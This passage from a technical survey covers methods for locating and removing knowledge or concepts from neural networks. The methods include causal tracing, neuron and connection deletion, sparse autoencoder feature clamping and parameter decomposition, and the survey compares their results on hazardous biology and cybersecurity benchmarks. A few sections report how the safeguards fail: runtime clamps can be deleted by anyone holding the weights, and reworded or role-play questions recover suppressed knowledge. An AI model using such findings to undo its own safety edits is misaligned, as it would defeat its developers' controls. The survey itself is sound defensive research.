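Because every combination appears once, each fitted weight is the average score with the component minus the average score without it. For "np", the weight of N is $(1+3+5+7)/4-(1+3+1+3)/4=2$, and the weights of H and G are also 2. For "pd", the weights are 2 for G, 4 for H and 0 for N.

We can't choose using the "np" weights alone, since they are all equal. Subtracting the "pd" weights gives 0 for G, −2 for H and 2 for N, so we should delete N. Shah and colleagues make the same kind of comparison when they edit a model. They compare each component's attributions on target examples with those on reference examples, and ablate the components with the largest difference.

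They used this to make a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet forget a single class. The components were its 22,720 convolutional filters, whose role is roughly that of neurons in an MLP. Ablating a small number of top-ranked filters sharply lowered accuracy on the chosen class but hardly changed average accuracy on the others.

The linear fit is only approximate. In our example, it predicts a score for "np" of 6 in the intact model (the true score is 7) and 4 without N (the true score is 3). It is wrong because N and H have an effect only together, and a linear model has to split that effect between them. Fitting also takes a lot of computation, since an ordinary regression with 22,720 unknown weights needs at least that many ablated runs.

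Gradients can estimate the effect of removing a weight with less compute. Setting a weight $\theta_i$ to zero changes the output by roughly $-\theta_i\,\partial f/\partial\theta_i$, which takes one backward pass to compute for all weights. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, built on an earlier procedure that scores channels in an image classifier this way, resets the most critical one, and repeats until the model misclassifies a given example. Their faster version resets the chosen channels and then fine-tunes them, and it outperformed other unlearning methods on three image datasets. They also tried picking the layers nearest the output or the input, without using the examples to be forgotten, but this either unlearned poorly or reduced accuracy too much.

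### Why the traced layer need not be the one to edit

Meng and colleagues reasoned that one should edit a fact where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using the language model GPT-J. For many facts, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, then edited the same facts at different layers and compared how well the edits worked.

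Tracing barely helped predict how well an edit would work. With ROME, the choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained only about 0.1 percentage points more. Some layers were better to edit than others for nearly all facts, including facts that tracing had located in other layers.

Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, since inserting a new fact might be the wrong test. One of them, fact erasure, lowers the probability of the true answer without inserting another. Tracing added nothing there either. It helped most, by about 3 points, when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which is almost what tracing measures.

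Even when tracing correctly finds the source of an answer, that location may not be the best place to edit, because an edit to a later layer can cancel the answer while leaving its source intact. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against using tracing to choose the layer if the aim is to change the model's output. It leaves open whether the location matters for removing the stored information.

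### Editing where facts are looked up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) starts from a two-stage account of how language models recall facts. First, MLP layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream at the subject's name. Later, attention heads and further MLP layers extract the fact the prompt calls for. On this account, editing the second stage may only stop the model from using a fact, while editing the first could damage the stored fact itself.

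They used two datasets: a set of questions about which sport an athlete plays, and CounterFact, a standard collection of facts for testing edits. For the athletes, they looked for the MLP layers where a simple classifier could start to read the sport from the activations. For CounterFact, they traced which MLP layers feed the attention heads that extract the answer. They then trained only the chosen parts to forget or change facts, in several open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained parts selected by causal tracing or a gradient-based version of it, and models without any localization.

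Several of these approaches changed the answers on the original prompts, but they differed in harder tests. Models edited in the lookup layers were less likely to give the old answer when the question came in another format, such as multiple choice. Retraining them on some of the forgotten facts brought back fewer of the other forgotten facts. Classifiers that read their middle layers recovered less of the original information, and editing the lookup layers had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

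Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide, since the parts it selected also did worse in their own tests. But they show that location can matter a great deal when the test is whether knowledge survives an edit.

But the lookup layers are easy to identify only because researchers had already studied this kind of recall closely, and because each athlete has just one sport to look up. An ability such as writing malware may have no comparable lookup stage. Better robustness also doesn't prove that the chosen layers held the facts. Proving that would take experiments with knowledge planted in known weights. A range of MLP layers is also a very coarse location, and the method still relies on training to find the right weights within it.

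### Whether a neuron is the right unit to delete

Neurons would locate a concept much more precisely if they were specific enough, but many interpretability researchers have long doubted that they are. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) described neurons as contributing to several features of a computation at once, in ways that depend on the context.

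Cammarata argues that the early evidence for this view came from faulty architectures and weak tools. Researchers could originally interpret almost no neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, Cammarata finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. One famous neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same news report cites two skeptics: Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

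More systematic work supports parts of the argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. They tested sparsity by keeping only the most active neurons on each token. In one large Qwen model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active expert modules raised the loss by just 2.9%.

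inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. Because the number still rises, larger models have more neurons to check on each token, even though each may be easy to describe.

Even a neuron that is easy to describe is safe to delete only if everything it does belongs to the concept, and Cammarata's examples often fail this test. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In smaller networks, neurons cover broader concepts, so one neuron stands for many kinds of car. It makes sense as a car neuron, but it can't be used to remove a single kind of car.

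Cammarata estimates that 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one counts as a single thing. Weak activity matters when deleting a neuron because deletion removes it too.

Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% covers only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes *at once*. It leaves out neurons like the "John" one, which are used for unrelated facts on different inputs, so the share of deletions that would cause unrelated damage could be higher.

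A further problem with single facts is that they are spread over many neurons, most of which, Shone and Dunlap find, represent concepts related to the fact. This makes the list of neurons easier to interpret but the fact harder to delete. If a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle partly through neurons for Seattle and for towers, deleting those neurons would harm many other facts about Seattle and towers. Deleting neurons seems better suited to removing a broad concept that has neurons largely to itself than to removing one fact.

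### Masking connections in image models

When a neuron serves several concepts, one option is to delete single connections instead of the whole neuron. Deng and colleagues do this in text-to-image models, although they call the connections neurons. Each connection is a single entry $W_{ij}$ in a weight matrix, linking input $j$ to output $i$. If a neuron helps draw both golf balls and oranges, the method can in principle delete only the connection that matters for golf balls.

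Before applying the contrast formula, they score each connection by

$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|\cdot|\cos(X_j,Y_i)|$$

Here $X_j$ is the input's activity across the positions in the image, and $Y_i$ is the output's activity. The score is high if the weight is large, the input is active, and the input and output vary together. This kind of image generator removes noise from a picture in many steps, so Deng and colleagues combine the scores over all 50, counting both how strongly and how often a connection responds. Without any training, they then set to zero the connections that rank near the top both for their output and for the whole layer.

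When several concepts are removed at once, the combined list of connections to remove includes some that the model uses to draw almost anything. Deng and colleagues therefore spare any connection flagged for a large enough share of the concepts. With ten concepts and a threshold of one half, a connection flagged for five or more would stay. This rule protects only connections that the removed concepts share. If oranges aren't among those concepts, a connection flagged only for golf balls would be removed even though it might also matter for drawing oranges.

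In a test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ten kinds of object, including chain saws, churches and golf balls, an image classifier recognized the requested object in 90.3% of images before the edit and 1.9% after it. The edit removed under 0.3% of the model's connections. On ordinary captions, a score for how well the picture matches the text fell only from 31.4 to 29.6.

When Deng and colleagues removed five of the objects and kept the other five, recognition was 2.1% for the removed objects and 76.7% for the kept ones, down from an average of about 94% for the kept ones in the original model. Methods that removed the five objects much less thoroughly also scored around 77% on the kept ones, so it is unclear how much of the drop this particular edit caused. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that image quality suffers when the number of concepts reaches the hundreds.

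A list of connections can also become outdated as the model changes. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found that the set of neurons most relevant to a concept changes after every step of fine-tuning, so methods that choose the neurons once and then train them use an outdated list. Mansi and colleagues instead recompute the list throughout training, and report up to 14 times fewer successful attempts to make the edited model draw the removed concept. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem during the edit because they delete all the listed connections at once, but if someone later fine-tunes the model, other connections could take over the same role.

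## Locating and removing a concept with sparse autoencoders

Many neurons mix a concept with other things, so researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find better units than neurons. The SAE rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. To remove knowledge of viruses, researchers could look for virus features and switch them off, even if every neuron involved also represents other concepts.

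### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $h$ be the activations at one layer for one token. The encoder turns them into a list $a$ with one entry per feature, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $h$:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entry $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, which is never negative. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction $d_i$, the fixed vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The list of activities is much longer than $h$. The SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have tens of thousands of features or more, with a few hundred active at a time.

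Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from a large amount of text, while the language model itself stays frozen. The usual loss is

$$L=\|\hat h-h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second is a sparsity penalty, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses to build each reconstruction from only a few features. The function $\sigma$ also helps keep the number of active features small. It can be a plain ReLU, a JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels.

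Training SAEs for a large model is expensive, so most researchers use published ones. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a set of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

A small example shows what a feature can do that a neuron can't. Suppose a layer's activations are only two numbers wide and hold three features, for numpy, pandas and the plotting library matplotlib, in directions 120 degrees apart:

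$$d_{\text{numpy}}=(1,0),\quad d_{\text{pandas}}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad d_{\text{matplotlib}}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If the encoder uses these same directions, with a ReLU and no bias, the activation $(2,0)$ gives the numpy feature an activity of 2 and the other features 0, and the decoder returns $(2,0)$ exactly. Subtracting $2\,d_{\text{numpy}}$, the feature's activity times its direction, removes numpy. On pandas text the numpy feature has activity 0, so the same rule subtracts nothing. Erasing the numpy direction from every activation would have damaged the representations of both other libraries.

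The example works less well when a program uses two libraries. The activation $2\,d_{\text{numpy}}+d_{\text{pandas}}$ is $(1.5,\,0.87)$. The encoder gives numpy 1.5 and pandas 0, because the two directions partly cancel, and the decoder returns $(1.5,\,0)$. The missing $(0,\,0.87)$ is the reconstruction error, and editing the features can't change it because it isn't part of any feature.

### Finding the features that carry a concept

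The usual procedure is to choose a layer, rank its features by how active they are on forget text and on retain text, review the top-ranked features, and intervene on those that pass the review.

The effect of suppressing features depends heavily on the layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, suppressed the top features at six depths of a 26-layer Gemma model. Suppressing them at layer 3 lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions the most, and the effect shrank with depth.

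For the ranking, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, discarded every feature that was active on more than about 1% of retain tokens, and sorted the rest by how often they were active on forget text. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use two scores for each feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i=n_i^{\text{forget}}-n_i^{\text{retain}},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{A_i^{\text{forget}}}{A_i^{\text{retain}}+\epsilon}$$

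Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which the feature is active, $A_i$ is its total activity over all tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method takes the features with the largest $\Delta_i$ and keeps those whose $\rho_i$ exceeds a threshold. A punctuation feature that is active on 5,000 forget tokens and 4,500 retain tokens has a large $\Delta_i$ of 500, but if its average activity on those tokens is the same in both sets, its $\rho_i$ is only about 1.1, so the threshold excludes it. A feature that is active on three forget tokens and nothing else has a very large $\rho_i$, but its $\Delta_i$ is too small for it to be selected.

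Both scores measure what a feature responds to. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) instead rank features by their effect on the output. They multiply each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses, and keep features whose tokens clearly belong to the concept. They concede that this is less reliable in early layers.

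People still have to check the list, and the automated labels in public databases can mislead them. Among the biosecurity features that Ashuach and colleagues selected in a Gemma model, one had a label about flowers but was also active on text about viral replication. Another had a label about financial crises but was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Either the labels were incomplete or the features mix these topics, in which case suppressing them would also make the model worse at handling harmless text.

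### Setting features to zero, and below zero

Farrell and colleagues tried the obvious intervention in 2024 on two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each. They used only the WMDP biology questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, to be fairly sure it knew the answer. For the older model, gemma-2b-it, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

One feature in the middle of that model was active on text about evolution, natural selection and mutations. A question about antibiotic resistance in bats activated it strongly. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the feature's activity with a negative number $-c$ wherever the feature was active, an operation called clamping:

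$$h\leftarrow h-(a_i+c)\,d_i\qquad\text{if }a_i>0$$

At $c=5$ little had changed. Between $c=10$ and $c=15$ the probability of the right answer began to fall, and at around $c=20$ the model gave a particular wrong answer a probability above 0.99. The loss on general web text had hardly risen by then, and scores on unrelated exam questions held steady up to $c=30$.

It is unclear why zeroing did so little. Other features, or the reconstruction error, may carry enough of the same information, or later layers may compute it again. However, in the course project *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, ablating one Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma-2-2b significantly worsened the model's answers about Harry Potter. There are no later layers there that could have restored the information.

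Clamping a feature to a negative value removes it but can also activate other features. In the three-library example, clamping numpy from 2 to −2 turns $(2,0)$ into $(-2,0)$. The encoder then outputs 1 for both pandas and matplotlib, although neither was active before. On the question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the clamped model gave a wrong answer with certainty, whereas a model that had never learned about the subject would presumably guess.

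Clamping 10 to 50 features at once in the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, let Farrell and colleagues match the forgetting produced by RMU, a method that pushes the activations of hazardous text towards a meaningless vector. Clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but seemed to raise the loss on web text less.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the selected features' own directions mattered by clamping a randomly chosen feature whenever a selected one was active. With this change, gemma-2-2b-it forgot much less and suffered more damage. In gemma-2b-it, the older model, random features worked about as well as the selected ones. The encoder there may have served mainly to detect biology text, with any large disturbance being enough to spoil the answer. They cite evidence that RMU works partly this way too.

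### Clamping only when the topic comes up

If a feature is slightly active on harmless text, the rule above sets it to a large negative number. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, therefore raised the threshold so that the clamp acts only when a feature is clearly active. As justification, they report that features in their SAE were rarely exactly zero. This is surprising because a similar SAE used by Farrell and colleagues had only about 59 of its 16,000 features active on an average token.

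A second version, Refusal Clamp, separates detection from disruption completely. If any of ten biology features exceeds the threshold, it sets one other feature, which an automated label associates with refusals, to −500. Khoriaty and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma-2-2b, with accuracies in percent:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated exam subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 57.1 |
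| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Raised threshold | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Refusal Clamp removed the most targeted knowledge but also did the most damage to the model's other abilities. On a combined score that Khoriaty and colleagues devised, it got 0.82 and RMU got 0.81, a difference too small to show which is better. The models treated with each method kept producing gibberish when an automated attack searched for a suffix that would bring back the right answer, but Khoriaty and colleagues describe this attack as preliminary and underpowered.

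Other researchers have refined the same idea. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) adds a classifier that decides whether to intervene on each input. It chooses features by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to them. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues find that partly suppressing a feature gives more precise control, and that adjusting the suppression to how the feature behaves on a concept disturbs the model least on general text.

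All these methods intervene while the model runs. A clamp is code inserted between two layers, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Deleting the code restores the original model, including the knowledge the clamp suppressed. Khoriaty and colleagues call this trivial for anyone who has the weights. A developer could publish the SAE as an extra layer of the model, but users could remove it. Clamping therefore suits only services whose users never get the weights.

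### What reconstruction error costs

There are two ways to apply an edit to the features. One is to change the list $a$ and pass the decoder's output to the next layer in place of $h$. The other is to subtract the unwanted features from $h$ itself. For example, the earlier activation $(1.5,\,0.87)$ contains both numpy and pandas. Setting numpy to zero makes the decoder return $(0,0)$, which removes pandas too. Subtracting $1.5\,d_{\text{numpy}}$ from the activation instead leaves $(0,\,0.87)$, for which the encoder gives pandas an activity of 0.75.

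Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found the same problem in real models. Replacing activations with their reconstructions worsened performance on retained text and Wikipedia even before they removed any features. They therefore always subtract features from the original activations. This avoids the damage but keeps the reconstruction error, including any part of the unwanted concept it contains. *Language Defaults Before Content* treats the relative size of the error as a limit on what any analysis of features can establish.

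The error is probably worst for narrow targets. Suppose an activation is a sum of unrelated concepts, and let $E_j$ be the average squared length of concept $j$'s contribution. If the SAE captures a fraction $C_j$ of it, the reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

Capturing concepts with a large $E_j$ lowers the training loss most, whatever their importance to the model's answers. Zehavi and colleagues compared the energy of the background and the target in a small Qwen model, with TOFU's invented authors as the target. The three strongest directions in the background, which was the activations of retained and Wikipedia text, had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left over in the forget text. At that ratio, capturing another 0.3% of the background lowers the loss as much as capturing the whole target. They call this a simplified account of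 the incentive, and don't claim that an SAE can never learn such a target.

Their remedy, SCALPEL, changes how the SAE is trained. They rewrite the facts about each author in many ways, and add a loss term that rewards features for staying the same across the rewritings and differing from those on retained text. With an ordinary SAE, the best features for an author were on average about 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 24.5 times with SCALPEL. In three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, SCALPEL clearly outperformed the ordinary SAE and was competitive with RMU and gradient difference. But it needs a new SAE for each request, and it also works only while the model runs, so the facts stay in the weights.

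### Training the model to keep the features silent

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, uses the SAE only during training. It fine-tunes the model so that the selected features are no longer active on forget text, and then discards the SAE. The main part of the loss is

$$L=\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[a_i\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\big[\|h-h_0\|^2\big]+\gamma\,L_{\text{coherence}}$$

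where $a_i$ averages over the selected features and $h_0$ is the original model's activation. The last term keeps the final layer's activations close to the original on a few harmless sentences about the topic, so that the model can still write fluently about it. The full version also penalizes the average activity of all features on forget text. The updates are low-rank matrices added to the existing weights, so the change is permanent.

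Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and compared the methods at their best settings. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for the original model, RMU and CRISP, in that order. The related questions come from school and college exams in biology or computer science.

| Model and target | Hazardous questions | Related harmless questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | 68.3 / 34.5 / 30.9 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 74.1 | 61.2 / 59.5 / 60.3 |
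| Gemma-2-2B, biosecurity | 55.3 / 27.8 / 29.7 | 55.3 / 48.8 / 54.5 | 46.3 / 42.8 / 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0 / 33.7 / 29.4 | 54.0 / 55.0 / 53.0 | 61.2 / 61.2 / 58.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9 / 28.7 / 27.3 | 39.0 / 36.0 / 38.0 | 46.3 / 44.8 / 46.3 |

CRISP's clearest advantage is in biology, where it preserved nearly all of the harmless knowledge that RMU damaged. The differences are smaller in cybersecurity, where Llama lost more general knowledge with CRISP than with RMU. Text about biology was also more fluent after CRISP than after RMU, but less fluent than the original model's. On a scale from 0 to 2, Llama's fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU.

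CRISP may still only hide the facts, because it trains the model to produce activations in which a fixed encoder no longer detects the features. Training could achieve this by removing the information or by moving it to directions that the encoder doesn't read. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that traces may remain, and they don't guarantee complete removal.

Few studies check whether SAE features contribute anything that random directions would not. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on models that write by filling in masked words instead of predicting one token after another. Training a model to silence SAE directions gave about the same accuracy on cybersecurity questions as training it to silence matched random directions. Silencing the SAE directions did more harm to general knowledge, with 12% empty answers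 on MMLU against 4% for the random ones. The test used only 25 questions per subject, so the evidence is weak.

### Rewriting the vectors that neurons write

PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, applies the SAE to the model's weights. Because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also split those vectors into features. If a neuron's vector contains both a Harry Potter feature and a feature for trains, PISCES can in principle remove the first and keep the rest of the vector.

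Let $m_f^i$ be how strongly feature $f$ appears in the vector of neuron $i$, and let $\hat m_f$ be the largest such value in the layer. For each feature of the concept, PISCES selects every neuron with $m_f^i\ge\tau\,\hat m_f$, sets the feature's value in that neuron's vector to $-\mu\,\hat m_f$, decodes the result and writes it back into the weight matrix. The threshold $\tau$ controls how many neurons change, and $\mu$ controls how far below zero the feature goes.

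Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium, from two models. They also ran a relearning test, in which they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. All scores are percentages of the original model's performance:

| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
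|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2b, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

Before relearning, RMU and PISCES performed almost equally on Llama. After relearning, nearly all the knowledge RMU had removed came back, while PISCES kept about a third from returning. On Gemma, the editing method MEMIT did as well as PISCES in the relearning test, at 52.1%, but it reduced the model's MMLU performance by over 40%.

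PISCES seems to remove some of the stored information, but more than half of it came back. Since the new text didn't contain the answers, most of what returned was probably still in the weights. PISCES edits only the MLP layers, not the attention heads or embeddings. It also can't remove anything that the SAE didn't capture as a feature. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features of their own, and worse for uranium, which didn't.

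PISCES writes reconstruction error permanently into the weights, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues change only the neurons where a feature is strong. MMLU accuracy still tended to be lower after removing concepts with more selected features, with a correlation of −0.64 across the eleven concepts. The researchers think accumulated error is the likely cause.

Splitting up the vectors doesn't solve every problem of shared neurons either. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron presumably writes the same "John" feature in its two unrelated uses, so removing that feature would harm both uses.

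### Using features to steer a weight update

SSPU, the method of Wang and colleagues, is a modified RMU. It takes the random target vector from the space spanned by the features that are least active on forget text. It also adds a term to the loss that discourages other changes to the weights:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_p\big\|(I-UU^\top)(p-p_0)\big\|^2$$

Here $p-p_0$ is the change to a weight vector, and the columns of $U$ span the directions of the features most active on forget text. Only the part of the change outside this span is penalized.

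Wang and colleagues tested SSPU on gemma-2-2b-it with the WMDP cybersecurity questions. SSPU lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 23.9%, while RMU lowered it to 27.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so the part of SSPU's lead that falls below 25% doesn't show further forgetting. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.1% with SSPU and to 39.8% with RMU. The two methods had about equal side effects on MMLU. For comparison, the researchers also suppressed one cybersecurity feature while the model ran. This lowered WMDP accuracy to 29.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 35.8% and the arithmetic score fell to zero.

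The single-feature edit also failed when Wang and colleagues reworded the hazardous questions, for example as a story or a role-play. Accuracy rose to between 33% and 42%, about what the unedited model scored on the original questions. SSPU kept accuracy at or below 25%, but like RMU, it changes weights only in a few early layers, so any facts stored in later layers remain.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives the update a more meaningful target than a random vector. Some SAE features are active mainly on names that are familiar to the model, and others mainly on unfamiliar names. The method trains the model so that the name to be forgotten activates the second kind instead of the first. This imitates a model that never learned about the person, without retraining one. At the setting that preserved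 other knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on questions about 100 real people fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, so it still answered nearly half of them correctly. The best version of RMU reached 56.9% with similar side effects. The middle and later layers also held fewer words associated with the person, whereas gradient ascent left these words almost unchanged even when it was run until the model's answers failed.

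### A model that reads French but no longer writes it

An accurate feature label may still be a poor guide to what a model loses when the feature is removed. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) found that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 largely stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood French and its MMLU scores held up. The study concludes that such edits change what a model tends to say but leave its knowledge intact.

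An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched its output from English to another language with up to 90% success. A single feature can't contain a language's vocabulary and grammar, so it more likely selects which language the model uses.

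Such a switch is easy to mistake for the concept of French under the usual ranking, which compares how active features are in French and in other text. Nearly every next word in French text is also French, so a feature that only sets the output language is active throughout French text and silent elsewhere, just like a feature that recognizes French. Much of what the model uses to understand French is probably shared with other languages and would therefore rank low. The removed unit controlled the choice to write French, and only a comprehension test could show that the model still understood the language. In the numpy example, a model might stop writing "np" but still interpret "np.array" correctly when it reads someone else's program.

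Methods that change the weights can be just as shallow. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after ordinary unlearning by fine-tuning. The activations were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only towards the output.

Even a feature that perfectly matches a concept only describes the activations at one layer, and doesn't identify the weights that produced them. The list of features isn't fixed either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a second SAE would find the same features.

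## Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weight matrices as a sum of pieces, each meant to do one small part of the network's work, so a piece can be deleted by subtracting it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They suggested that it might make unlearning more precise, because it describes a network in terms of its weights, which are what someone editing the network would change.

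### Four demands on the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues choose among the many possible splits of a matrix with four demands:

1. The pieces add up to the network's actual weights.
2. On any input, the network needs as few pieces as possible.
3. Switching off the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The second demand does much of the work. Take the two ways of splitting the two-by-two matrix from the first section:

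$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the activations on real text always point along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, the left-hand split needs only one piece per input, because the other piece reads 0, while the right-hand split needs both. If the activations point along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the right-hand split needs only one piece and the left-hand split needs both. So the correct split depends on the data the network processes as well as on its weights.

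A piece can also be unneeded because its output makes no difference later, for example if it feeds a neuron that the ReLU sets to zero anyway. This is why a matrix can have more useful pieces than it has rows or columns. The standard example is the toy network that compresses five features into two numbers. Its matrices have rank two, so an ordinary factorization finds at most two pieces, and most inputs need both. Splitting each matrix into five overlapping pieces, one per feature, works better because an input with one active feature then needs only one piece from each matrix. The ReLU removes the interference from the others.

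### From APD to SPD

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network into components that each contain a value for every weight in the network. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up only the components with the highest estimates and trains this sum to reproduce the original network's output. Other loss terms train all the components to add up to the original weights and penalize high-rank components.

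On toy networks with five and forty features, APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% and 7% too short, respectively. It also has three practical problems. In the worst case, its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. The user has to guess how many components an input needs, and a wrong guess spoils the result. Gradients are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

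*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, replaces the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. It trains small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of it the network must keep on a given input, so the number of active subcomponents isn't fixed. SPD tests these predictions by ablating subcomponents by random amounts. On the same two toy networks, the lengths were within about 1% of the true values.

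Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 pieces, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that the network uses together, which amounts to one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because of a bad guess about the number of active components. If they are right, deleting one function would require editing the matrix leading into the neurons, because no part of the matrix leading out belongs to that function alone.

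SPD still had to be adapted to text because its auxiliary networks processed each position separately. A word that occurs twice in a sentence could get the same score both times, even if only one occurrence matters. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, added a small attention layer that lets the score depend on context. They applied the method to GPT-2-small with only two sentences about athletes and found that suppressing one or two rank-one directions made the model less likely to name an athlete's sport.

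### How VPD learns a decomposition

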